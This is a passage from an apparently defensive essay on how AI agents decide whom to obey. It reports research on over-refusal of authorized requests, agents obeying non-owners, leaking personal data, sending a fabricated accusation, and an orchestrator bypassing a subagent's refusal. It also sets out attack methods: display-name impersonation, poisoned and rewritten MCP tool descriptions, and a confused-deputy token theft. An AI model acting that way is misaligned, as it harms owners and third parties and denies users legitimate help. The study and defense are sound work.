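Comparing the requested address with the one on file would have stopped the 2026 attack, but it also turns away owners who have lost access to a work email after changing jobs, or have lost their phone and its number. An owner who has lost both the email and the phone has no existing channel for confirming the request. The software can't distinguish her from the attacker, since both lack the password and ask to use an address that isn't on the account.

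Stack Overflow's proposed fix includes sample code that allows the change only if the logged-in user owns the account. The code identifies the user from the login session, so nothing typed in the chat can affect the result. That is a good rule for a logged-in user who wants to change an address. But a locked-out user has no logged-in session, so the same check would refuse everyone the recovery tool was built for.

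The address on file may also be a thief's, if the thief has already replaced the owner's. A strict comparison then protects the thief and rejects the real owner, whose address no longer matches. MacRumors reports that some victims of the May attacks could not get their accounts back through the assistant and had no way to reach a human, though Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got hers back in five to ten minutes. A service that keeps a history of earlier addresses and devices can at least ask whoever used the account before the recent change.

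For everyone else, the service needs other evidence tying the person to the account. Meta's 2025 post mentions recognizing familiar devices and an optional selfie video. A video helps only if there is something to compare it with, and a shop's account may contain no pictures of its owner. Somebody then has to weigh incomplete evidence, and Schneier's objection applies much more strongly here than it did to the original bug. If the assistant may waive the comparison when a story seems convincing, attackers will make their stories more convincing. Meta could let the assistant collect the evidence while a trained person, or a fixed rule that the chat can't alter, decides. That would take longer than five seconds and cost money, which may be tolerable if the assistant can handle the easy cases alone.

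Limiting what a claimant can do also helps a little. Someone with a plausible but unproven claim might be allowed to freeze an account, but not to read its messages or use the services connected to it. A freeze would contain a thief who was already inside, although strangers could also freeze accounts to harass their owners. The service could then send a warning to every address and device on file and wait several days before handing over control. A genuine owner who had lost access to all of them would get back in late, and an attacker would succeed only if nobody objected. The Obama White House account was dormant, so a warning about it might have gone unread until the waiting period ended.

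## OpenClaw: letting a new contact message the agent

Meta's support assistant sent a code to the newcomer's address and treated the newcomer's reply as permission. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, also sends newcomers a code, but the code does nothing until the assistant's owner approves it. People run OpenClaw on their own computers. It connects a language model of their choice to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, and gives the model tools, a lasting memory and scheduled tasks. An owner who lets a friend message it is letting that friend write to a program that may be able to read the owner's files and run commands on the owner's machine.

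### From first message to approval

Messages reach the model through a gateway, a program on the owner's computer that decides which ones to let in. The procedure for admitting a new sender is known as pairing. OpenClaw's *Pairing* sets out the steps, and OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI* covers the commands:

1. A stranger sends the assistant a direct message, for example on Telegram.
2. The gateway finds that the stranger's account is not on its list of approved senders. It replies with an eight-character code and keeps the message from the model.
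3. The owner types `openclaw pairing list telegram` at the command line to see the waiting requests, with the code and account for each.
4. The owner types `openclaw pairing approve telegram` followed by the code.
5. The gateway adds the account to its allowlist, the stored list of senders it will accept, and lets that account's direct messages through from then on.

The model isn't involved in this and never receives the stranger's first message, so the stranger cannot use that message to get it to do anything.

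A code expires after an hour. The gateway holds at most three pending requests for each account the assistant has on a messaging service, and ignores further ones until there is room. The owner can also approve requests in a control panel. Dismissing a request removes it but doesn't block the sender, who can ask again.

Pairing is the default among four policies for direct messages, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes:

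| Policy | What the gateway does when an unknown person writes |
|---|---|
| `pairing` | Sends a code and ignores the person until the owner approves |
| `allowlist` | Blocks the person and offers no code |
| `open` | Lets anyone through, provided the owner has also put an asterisk, meaning "everyone", in the allowlist |
| `disabled` | Ignores all direct messages |

Pairing comes close to the out-of-band confirmation that Meta's assistant lacked. An existing principal approves the change on the owner's command line, which the sender cannot write to. But if the assistant has unrestricted use of the same computer, text on a web page or a message from another contact might lead it to run the approval command itself. The command requires administrator rights, so the owner needs to keep those out of the assistant's reach. *Lessons from Penetration Tests* lists one protection that should help,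 a sandbox that separates the commands the model runs from the rest of the computer.

### Guessing a code and approving the wrong person

The codes consist of capital letters and digits, without the easily confused 0, O, 1 and I. That leaves 36 − 4 = 32 symbols, so the number of possible codes is:

32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

There are about 1.1 trillion possible codes. If three requests are waiting and an attacker can somehow try a thousand codes a second for the full hour, the chance of guessing any of the three is about 3 × 3,600,000 / 1.1 trillion, or one in 100,000.

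But an attacker has no reason to guess a code, because the gateway sends him a valid one for his own request. He lacks access to the approval command, and anyone with that access could list the codes, so a longer code would add almost no security.

The code is useful mainly for matching an account to a person. If a friend phones the owner and reads out the code, the owner has good reason to think the request came from that friend. The code provides no such evidence if the owner copies it from the list or clicks the button in the control panel. The owner then has to recognize the account from its number and any other details the messaging service supplies, and people tend to recognize names more easily than numbers.

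Suppose the manager of the small firm is expecting a message from her new accountant. A stranger who knows this could write first under the accountant's name. If she approves the request, the stranger gets access even though every part of the procedure has worked. The queue's cap of three requests spares her a flood of them, but it also lets a stranger with only three accounts fill every place. The gateway would then ignore the real accountant until a place became free.

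A mistake can do the most harm on the first approval. If the assistant has no "command owner" yet, approving a sender from the command line also gives the sender that role. A command owner can change the assistant's configuration and approve dangerous commands. The rule makes sense if the first sender is the owner, writing from their own phone. Later approvals never add command owners, and the control panel has a separate checkbox for granting the role.

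But OpenClaw does not automatically give the command owner role to people the owner adds to the allowlist by hand. If an owner added her own phone number that way and then approved a friend from the command line, the friend would become the command owner. The owner would have given the friend control while apparently agreeing only to receive messages.

### What an approved contact can do

Approval covers direct messages only. For group chats, the owner separately chooses which groups the assistant accepts and who in them may give it tasks. The owner can therefore let someone use the assistant privately but not in a group, or the reverse.

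OpenClaw also distinguishes between who can trigger the assistant and whose text it can see. Someone who cannot trigger it may still have their words reach the model when an approved person replies to them, quotes them or writes in the same thread. By default, the gateway passes all such text along. The owner can restrict it to text from approved senders, with an optional exception for a quoted message. OpenClaw treats reports that the model can see outsiders' text as suggestions for tightening the settings, unless the reporter shows that the text bypassed a security boundary. This policy is defensible, but a quoted message can carry a prompt injection just as an email can.

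By default, direct messages from different people all share one session, meaning one continuing conversation with the model. This is convenient for one person who starts a task on WhatsApp and finishes it on Telegram, but it causes problems when two people message the agent. If the manager discusses a redundancy with her assistant in the morning, that discussion is still in the conversation when a newly approved contact writes in the afternoon. The contact's messages are also still there when she gives her next instruction.

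An owner can set `dmScope` to `per-channel-peer`, which gives each sender on each service a separate conversation. Approving a second person does not change this setting. OpenClaw's security check recommends separate conversations when it detects several people sending direct messages, but the owner has to run the check and make the change.

People in separate conversations still share the same tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares the authority its owner has given it. OpenClaw supports one trusted operator, or one team whose members trust one another, per gateway. People who might act against each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate operating system accounts.

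Pairing controls who may talk to the assistant, but not what they may ask for. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in the late April 2026 code of OpenClaw and three related programs. OpenClaw checked whether a sender was the owner, but it used the result only to block a few owner-only tools and didn't pass it to the model. For every sender, it also loaded the same files into the model's context, including the owner's profile and the assistant's long-term memory. When someone reported this, the maintainers closed the report as "not planned" because they design for a single trusted operator.

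The related program IronClaw kept a reliable identifier for each user but left it out of the model's prompt. SecLawAI, another related program, gave the model the sender's Telegram first name, which the sender can change. Written rules about whom a model should obey help little if the model cannot tell who is writing.

Group messages had a similar problem. *LivePI* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests, found that OpenClaw added them to the conversation in the "user" role, which it also used for the owner, but labeled tool output separately. In the tests, attacks through group chats often succeeded, and the paper names the shared role as one of the main causes. Blocking owner-only tools did not solve this, because a group member could still influence how the model used the remaining tools.

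These findings may not hold for every service or version. In the Discord experiment, an agent running on OpenClaw did see the account number behind a copied display name. But an agent can see an account number without knowing what its holder is allowed to ask for.

The manager therefore should not pair the man from the trade fair with the assistant that pays her suppliers. She could run a second assistant on its own gateway, with access only to her free hours, and pair him with that one. She would have to maintain an extra program, but even a mistaken approval would expose little beyond her calendar.

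### When approvals spread

The protection pairing offers depends on the gateway applying each approval only where the owner intended. Two published flaws in early 2026 undermined this protection. Both were in BlueBubbles, an optional plugin that connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) reports that when the allowlist for direct messages was empty, the plugin treated anyone who sent a direct message as authorized, even under the `pairing` and `allowlist` policies. The assistant could therefore accept strangers when its owner had approved nobody. This probably affected careful owners too, since someone relying on pairing had little reason to fill in the allowlist by hand. Version 2026.2.22 fixed the flaw.

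The other flaw let a person whom the owner had approved only for direct messages send messages and reactions to the assistant in a group that should have excluded them. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) reports that version 2026.2.25 checked group members against the list of people approved by pairing, as well as the list for groups. Version 2026.2.26 fixed this. The project regards the flaw as an inconsistency in authorization, since the owner already trusted the person to some extent.

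GitLab gives both flaws a severity of 4.3 out of 10. The score for the empty allowlist assumes a small effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality. This seems low for an assistant that can read its owner's mail, because a stranger who gets through can ask to see it.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026), a third flaw meant that versions before 2026.4.21 could treat an ordinary sender as the command owner. This could happen only if the assistant used a particular kind of plugin, its allowlist contained an asterisk, and no command owner was named. The asterisk was meant to let anyone write to the assistant, but it also let anyone run owner-only commands.

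In each case the software used a list to decide something the list did not record. An account number in a list doesn't show what its holder may do, so the holder's permissions depend on which code reads the list and how it interprets an empty one. Some of this ambiguity is part of the design. OpenClaw's documentation still warns that an empty allowlist can leave typed commands that begin with a slash open to everyone on that service.

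The project handles phones and other devices more strictly. An approval for a device records the role and powers the owner granted. If the device later requests more, the gateway leaves the old approval unchanged and creates a new request. An approval for a person could work the same way, with "direct messages only" stored in the record.

Owners can also extend approvals too far by mistake. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's allowlists apply at several levels, from the whole system down to individual tools, with complicated rules for which level takes precedence. An owner can write a policy that is formally valid but differs from what they intended, so an audit may miss the mistake.

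### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., February 2026) tested what people could get OpenClaw agents to do once they could contact them. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, unrestricted use of the command line, and permission to rewrite its own instructions.

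The agents did most of what non-owners asked, unless a request looked plainly harmful. At one researcher's request, the two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files without involving their owner. An agent gave the 124 email records to a researcher who had first complained about a real fault, a lost email. He rejected each remedy the agent offered and accused it of breaching his privacy, and the agent apologized. He asked for the records only after that, specifying the columns he wanted.

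An agent's response could depend more on how a request was worded than on what it would reveal. Another agent refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when he asked for the email itself, it sent the full text, including the Social Security number and a bank account number. Denying the non-owner access to the mailbox would have been simpler than a rule against disclosing certain facts, which would have to cover every document that contains them.

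One agent had published researchers' names without their consent. When one of them reproached it and demanded a series of increasingly large remedies, it gave in, removing names from its memory and eventually agreeing to leave the Discord server. Its owner then told it that the server belonged to the agent and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone, and it immediately decided to stay. The owner still had full control of the agent, but only because he was there to notice what was happening.

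Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded by copying the owner's display name and opening a new private channel. Shapira and colleagues later used the same method to get the agent to send everyone on its mailing list an invented accusation against a named person. OpenClaw records a command owner by account number, so a copied name should not have been enough to run owner-only commands. But the agents had no restrictions on their other tools, which they could use to delete files and send email.

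A non-owner gained more lasting influence through the shared rules document, or "constitution", because he could keep editing it. He added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one, the agent was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied.

The agent agreed to rules at a link whose contents could change later. An allowlist of senders would not have prevented this if the owner had already approved the non-owner. If the agent had kept a fixed copy of the text and asked the owner before replacing it, the later edits could not have taken effect unnoticed.

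The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused to pass on a fake system announcement with encoded instructions. It also ignored commands hidden in an image and rejected more than fourteen variations of made-up configuration tags. An agent declined to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher described the request as a harmless exercise. The agent that had given away the Social Security number refused to alter the stored emails directly, although it had access to the files.

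In another case, one of the Claude agents warned the other that a researcher was probing both of them for access to files. The second agent, which had been complying, said it would stop. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in its memory files, so the agent may not have remembered it later.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers looked for single counterexamples rather than trying to estimate failure rates. They also did not record every unsuccessful attempt. They describe their set-up as "homebrewed", and it ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. They did not test pairing, which would have made it harder for a total stranger to message the agent. But the researchers were mostly members of the same lab and their collaborators, so an owner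 might well have approved them.

*ClawSafety* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the experiment to draw the stronger conclusion that the agents' inability to reliably tell owners from non-owners is a structural weakness rather than a fixable bug. Case studies of an unprotected set-up cannot establish that the weakness is structural. Testing that claim requires giving models the missing information and seeing whether they use it.

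### Measuring whether models obey the wrong person

Siu and colleagues did this with ten models in April and May 2026. They invented a consulting firm with six employees and wrote 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. In some pairs, for example, the request is about a file, and it comes from an employee with access to the file in one scenario and an employee without access in the other. In other pairs, the request is in a document, and the scenarios differ in who wrote the document or what the session's permissions allow.

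A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right. Without information about permissions, the two halves look the same to the model. If it carries out the request with probability p each time, it passes with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The researchers then added a label showing who wrote each document, a list of permissions, or both. Finally, they calculated what would happen if software outside the model also blocked every unauthorized action.

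| What the model received | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither label nor permissions | 40.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Author labels | 54.4% | 63.2% | 20.1% |
| List of permissions | 83.3% | 61.0% | 45.9% |
| Both | 85.6% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| Both, with outside blocking | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

The top row corresponds to what OpenClaw gave the model at the time. Telling models who has which permissions more than doubled the share of unauthorized requests they refused, which counts against the idea that models can't tell authorized requests from unauthorized ones. But they still carried out about one unauthorized request in seven, which would be a high rate for an assistant with access to a bank account.

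The information hardly affected how often models helped people who were entitled to help. In every condition, models failed to complete 37% to 39% of authorized requests. Blocking could not reduce these failures, because software outside the model cannot carry out an action that the model never attempts. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals that cited the sensitivity of the material without mentioning who was asking. In another 12%, the model claimed that a permission was missing when nothing it had received indicated this. The rate of mistaken refusals is lower than 37%, since some runs failed because they reached a limit of five turns or tried to read a file that the test didn't supply.

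The models also erred in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. With both kinds of information, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of the authorized ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best combined score, 64.4%.

An attacker might also forge the information. Siu and colleagues put a false author label or a false grant of permission inside a document, and models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed it. These forgeries were simple, and an attacker who adapted to the model's responses might succeed more often.

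Newer models may handle the trade-off between secrecy and helpfulness better. In Yang and colleagues' office scenarios, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for keeping records from people without access and 92.9 for helping those who had it. GPT-5.2 kept every record private but scored only 61.2 for helpfulness. The scenarios differ too much from those in *SudoBench* for a direct comparison, but GLM-5.3's result suggests that a model can guard a secret without refusing legitimate requests.

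Privacy protection also tended to weaken as conversations went on, mostly over the first six rounds. A contact who can message an assistant every day has far more rounds than that, so private information could become easier to get unless the software starts a new conversation or checks each request outside the model.

An agent can also exceed its authority when no stranger is involved, so keeping strangers out would not prevent all such mistakes. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents went beyond what their own user had authorized in 19.2% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

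The rate was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% when they did not. Asking may have prevented some of the mistakes, or the agents that asked may have been more careful anyway. If asking does help, an OpenClaw assistant would still need to know which of the people messaging it is the one to ask.

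## Model Context Protocol: installing an integration

OpenClaw can hold back a stranger's first message until the owner approves the sender. An integration's developer can reach the model without being approved as a contact, because software that offers an agent a tool also supplies a description of it, which the model reads before deciding whether to use the tool.

### Server, client, description and token

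Many integrations connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. In 2025 the project's blog announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. According to a July 2026 release post, the project's main developer kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as reading and changing a calendar. It may run on the vendor's computers or on the user's own. An MCP client is the part of an AI application that communicates with the server. When the manager of the small firm installs a calendar integration, she connects her assistant's client to the calendar company's server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, sets out what happens next:

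1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language, and the inputs it accepts.
3. The model reads the list along with the user's request and chooses a tool.
4. The client sends the model's choice and inputs to the server, and the model reads the result.

To reach a private account, the client also needs an access token, a string that shows the server what the user has allowed. The user typically signs in on a web page and approves permissions called scopes, such as permission to read files. The client then attaches the token to its requests, so the token never has to appear in the model's context.

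The token limits what the assistant can do with the calendar, but it doesn't restrict what the calendar company can write in a description.

### An author who can give orders

The integration lets the assistant move appointments, and it also lets the calendar company write text that the assistant reads. The manager did not mean to make the company a principal. But her assistant can't treat a tool description purely as information, the way it should treat an email, because a useful description includes directions, such as when to call the tool and how to write a date. The hard part is confining those directions to the tool they came with.

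A server can also supply general instructions, which the MCP blog compares to a user manual for the model. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a study by PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors, gives an example from the software company Aleph. Aleph's connector (the term Claude and ChatGPT use for an integration) instructs the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a tool returns wrong or incomplete results. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain sensitive data from the user's work.

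Aleph probably just wants to improve its product, but no user asked for these reports. An agent that sends them is following Aleph's orders, which makes Aleph a principal in this small matter.

A hostile author can go much further. Willison discusses a tool that adds two numbers, whose description includes an instruction to read a private file and pass its contents to the tool as an extra input. Because the agent has permission to read the file, the tool's author doesn't need it and only has to name the file, as the user of Hardy's compiler did.

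### A description that changed after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that works even if the user reads every tool description before installing anything. Invariant, a security company, connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious server that offered a "fact of the day" tool. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it.

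The second time the attacker's server started, it supplied a different description under the same name. The new description claimed that WhatsApp messages had to go through another phone number and include earlier messages as proof of identity. The agent sent its next WhatsApp message to the attacker's number, with the user's chat history attached.

The agent never had to call the fact tool. It read both tools' descriptions together, and this led it to misuse the WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to trust. Invariant notes that isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, since the server only supplied text.

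The agent's software asked for confirmation before sending the message, but the dialog identified the recipient only by a phone number, which the user might not recognize. The visible part of the message looked like an ordinary greeting, and the user would have had to scroll right to see the chat history.

In another experiment, the attacker had no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar text. This leaked the user's contacts, but only after Invariant adapted the wording. Invariant suggests the change may have been needed because models give tool descriptions more weight than tool results. If so, the author of an installed tool has more influence over the model than a stranger who can only send messages.

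Invariant, which sells protection against such attacks, showed that they could work but didn't measure how often. Models released since April 2025 may be harder to fool. But the current MCP specification still lets a server change its tools. Its rules for tools recommend that servers notify subscribed clients of changes but don't require clients to ask the user again.

A dishonest server can change a tool's description without sending the notification. The client can still detect the change, because it has to fetch the new text before the model can read it. A reviewer may have more trouble, since the specification allows a server to offer different tools to users with different permissions. An attacker could use this to show a company's security staff a list of tools that looks safer than the one its employees get.

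Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive, and clients can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. Clients must therefore distrust labels from servers they don't trust. According to the same post, most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust. In those clients, a user who installs a server also vouches for its labels, probably without having seen them.

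### How often connectors change

In July 2026, several outlets reported on PromptArmor's study. According to the headline of Antipov's *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, permissions changed in a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors within six weeks, but PromptArmor measured something broader than permission changes.

It tracked 2,517 connectors that were already available on the two services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. It counted a connector as changed if its tools, descriptions, permissions or certain other features differed, and 931 of them (37%) did. The changes included:

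| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accepted different inputs | 664 |
| Connectors that began supplying general instructions | 283 |
| New permission scopes | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate over | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |
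| Existing tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

Connectors rarely changed their permissions in the strict sense. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Brex's gained 16, and Dropbox's went from none to 8. These three account for 57 of the 86 new scopes. If PromptArmor counted each connector's scopes separately, at most 32 connectors requested new scopes, or about 1.3% of the total.

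That percentage understates how much more the agents could do, because a new tool can let an agent do more under a scope the user has already approved. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, with those that could write rising from 3 to 10 and those marked destructive from none to 4. PromptArmor counts the new tools but not the connectors that gained them, so its figures don't show how common such growth is.

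The study is not evidence of attacks, because vendors have ordinary reasons to add tools and rewrite descriptions. The vendors of many of the 283 connectors were adopting an instructions field that ChatGPT had just introduced. PromptArmor also has a commercial reason to make the changes sound alarming. It reports that users are rarely notified or asked to consent again, but gives no figure.

It does show how quickly an approval can go out of date. If someone had five connectors, each with an independent 37% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changed during the six weeks would be:

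1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.90

A connector can also bring in companies the user has never heard of. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to call a second AI service. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that a search of the user's Zoom meetings may go to any of ten outside AI suppliers. That supplier sees the user's query, and the agent may read text the supplier produced. The manager could investigate the calendar company thoroughly and still not know who its suppliers were.

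### One consent reused for another client

Consent can also go wrong when the approved software stays the same but someone else benefits from the approval. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes one such case, called a confused deputy problem.

Some MCP servers are intermediaries. Suppose the manager stores files with a company that has no MCP server, and another firm runs one that passes requests along. The storage company identifies each program that requests access by a client ID, and the intermediary uses one ID for everybody it serves. An attacker can then proceed as follows:

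1. The manager connects her assistant to the storage company through the intermediary. The storage company asks for her consent and stores a cookie, a small record in her browser, showing that she has approved the intermediary's ID.
2. The attacker registers his own program as a new client of the intermediary. He gives his own web address as the destination for authorization codes, which a client exchanges for a token.
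3. He sends the manager a link that starts an access request for his program.
4. When she clicks the link, the intermediary passes the request to the storage company under its usual ID.
5. The storage company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The intermediary sends a code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now reach the manager's files.

The storage company asked the right person for consent but recorded her answer under an ID that all the intermediary's clients share. It therefore cannot distinguish the attacker's program from her assistant, just as Tymshare's operating system could not determine who had chosen the compiler's output file.

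The attack needs a shared ID, clients that can register themselves, remembered consent, and an intermediary that doesn't ask for consent itself. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) removes the last condition by requiring an intermediary with a shared ID to obtain the user's consent for each self-registered client before forwarding its request.

The security guide requires the consent page to name the client, list the permissions, and show the address that will receive the token. The intermediary must also keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and protect the consent page against websites that try to forge a user's approval or hide the page inside their own pages. With these rules in place, the manager would click the link and see a request from a program she didn't recognize. She would be confirming the addition herself, on a page the attacker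 could not alter.

According to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July revision also discourages clients from registering themselves, though they still can. Under the preferred method, a client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes details about the client. This ties the client to a domain name, but it doesn't show that the user wants to connect it. A malicious program on the user's computer can also give a legitimate client's address as its ID, and the consent page would then display the legitimate client's name.

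Other rules prevent a user's consent to one server from being used at another. A server must reject any token not meant for it and must not pass the user's token on to another service. Servers also give out identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, which the model repeats in later calls. For servers that authenticate their users, the specification describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability". The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, so that nobody can change someone else's order just by guessing their cart number.

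The security guide recommends starting with tokens that have few scopes and requesting more when the agent attempts something that needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. A careless or greedy vendor can then ask for far more than the integration uses, and only the user or the authorization server can reduce the request. The guide also warns against silently changing what a scope allows, since the user's old consent would then cover something she never agreed to.

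### Permission to use a tool and permission for a particular call

An injected instruction can lead an agent to misuse its access even when every consent is current and every token is narrowly scoped. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale gives the example of a PDF whose hidden text leads an agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and start a password reset.

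*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether common software for building agents would catch such a call. The "capabilities" in the title are the tools available to an agent, not the unforgeable references of Hardy's systems. A capability gate controls which tools the agent has, while authorization, in the paper's sense, determines whether a particular call may go ahead with the amount and recipient the model has filled in.

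Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He looked for a check that runs by default, examines the values in each call before the tool runs, and blocks the call unless a fixed policy allows it. None of the three had one:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name and usually check that the inputs have the right form. A developer can add human approval, but it is not on by default.
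- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists, then runs it with the model's inputs.
- Stripe's toolkit limits the agent to certain actions and to whatever its Stripe key permits. Within those limits, it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies. Stripe may do further checks on its own servers, which the audit did not cover.

He then tested LangChain with a simulated merchant account. A prepared model output contained a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and LlamaIndex had the same gap in a companion test.

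His own program, ScopeGate, blocked the identical call because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on the operator's list, any restricted values are on their own lists, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some actions also require a key that guards against accidental repetition. ScopeGate blocks all other calls, including those that cause an error.

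ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also stopped all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal and could try again. The prepared attempts had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number". This special value counts as neither above nor below any limit, so a simple test for amounts over the ceiling did not reject it.

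The evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate work is weaker. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test, but a program that wrongly blocked one harmless call in five would also allow all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The audit identifies missing defaults that developers can fill, not flaws that let outsiders break in. How much these gaps matter depends partly on the model. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic presented unauthorized actions as necessary steps in the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted them 60.3% of the time, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini always attempted them, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The tasks were simulated and written by one person, so the percentages may not carry over to real use.

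ScopeGate only works if its lists never come from a model, even indirectly. So when a real supplier changes banks, a person has to verify the new account and add it. An attacker who can't get past the program may try to fool that person instead.

Kale's own proposal resembles Gallo's rule of tying each action to the request that caused it. Software outside the model would sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and each tool would refuse any other operation. If the request were "deal with this week's invoices", something would still have to work out which payments the manager meant.

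### Which failure each remedy stops

| Remedy | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned descriptions: the client gives the model only text that someone has approved | A later rewrite, as in the WhatsApp demonstration | Text that was hostile when the user approved it |
| Fresh consent after a change | New tools or permissions the owner doesn't want | Changes the owner approves without understanding them |
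| Consent for each client | An attacker's program using an earlier approval | Misuse by a client the owner has approved |
| Narrow tokens | Actions outside the approved scopes | Harmful actions within those scopes, or through other tools |
| Checks on each call's values | Payments or messages to unapproved recipients | Harmful calls that stay within the limits |
| Administrator approval | Employees connecting software nobody has reviewed | Changes made after the review |

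A narrow token for the "fact of the day" server would not have prevented the WhatsApp attack, because the agent used the WhatsApp server's legitimate access. Pinning would have kept the new description from the model. An approved list of recipients would have blocked the message even if the model had read the description, but the user would have had to approve each new recipient.

Asking users to approve every change would be tiresome, and people who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them. In PromptArmor's study, new tools, rewritten descriptions and changed inputs add up to 3,477 changes, or about 1.4 per connector. At that rate, someone with ten typical connectors would have faced about 14 requests in six weeks.

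The client could ask the user only about new scopes and new destructive tools. PromptArmor counted 86 new scopes and 196 new tools that OpenAI had marked destructive, or roughly one request every six weeks for the same person. The true rate would be somewhat higher, because the count of 196 excludes Claude. But the WhatsApp attack needed only a rewritten description, so the client would still have to pin the wording of descriptions.

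The client can pin a tool's description without interrupting the user by continuing to give the model the old description until someone reviews the new one. PolicyLayer, which sells security software, recommends requiring explicit approval before a changed tool replaces the old one, and identifying servers by a fingerprint of their code instead of by name. A fingerprint works for a server that the user downloads, but if the server runs on its vendor's computers, the vendor can change what a tool does without changing its description.

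Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) introduces a way for a company's administrator to approve a server once, after which employees get access according to their role. Employees no longer see a consent screen for each server, and they can't connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The administrator is outside the conversation, so text that an employee's agent reads cannot easily influence the approval.

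But an administrator's mistakes and a vendor's later changes affect everyone with access. If Dropbox's connector gains a tool for deleting files, employees who never saw a consent screen have little reason to notice. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* explains that Claude's administrators can set permissions for individual tools. A company could approve the eight Dropbox tools it has reviewed and block the next sixteen until someone reviews them.

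## Delegating to a subagent: an invoice task passed down a chain

A company can review an integration's tools one at a time. A subagent is harder to review because it plans its own steps, often with separate tools and credentials. The orchestrator, the agent that hands it the work, usually describes the job in ordinary language and may leave out a limit that the user set.

### Whom the subagent obeys

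The orchestrator is the subagent's principal, but it also works for someone, and its instructions can carry no more authority than that person gave it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that agents never treat another agent's request as proof of authorization. According to the report, language models are prone to this mistake because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. An agent can also exploit this weakness by launching a subagent that has a permission the agent lacks and asking the subagent to act.

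The subagent's reply counts as information, not orders. When another agent relays "the user has approved this", even that is only a report of an approval. Replies can still determine what happens. In one run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a subagent refused on security grounds to change a system file, so the orchestrator asked another subagent, which called the change safe and made it.

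### How a request to read became a payment

Surapani and colleagues work through an invented case in which both relationships go wrong:

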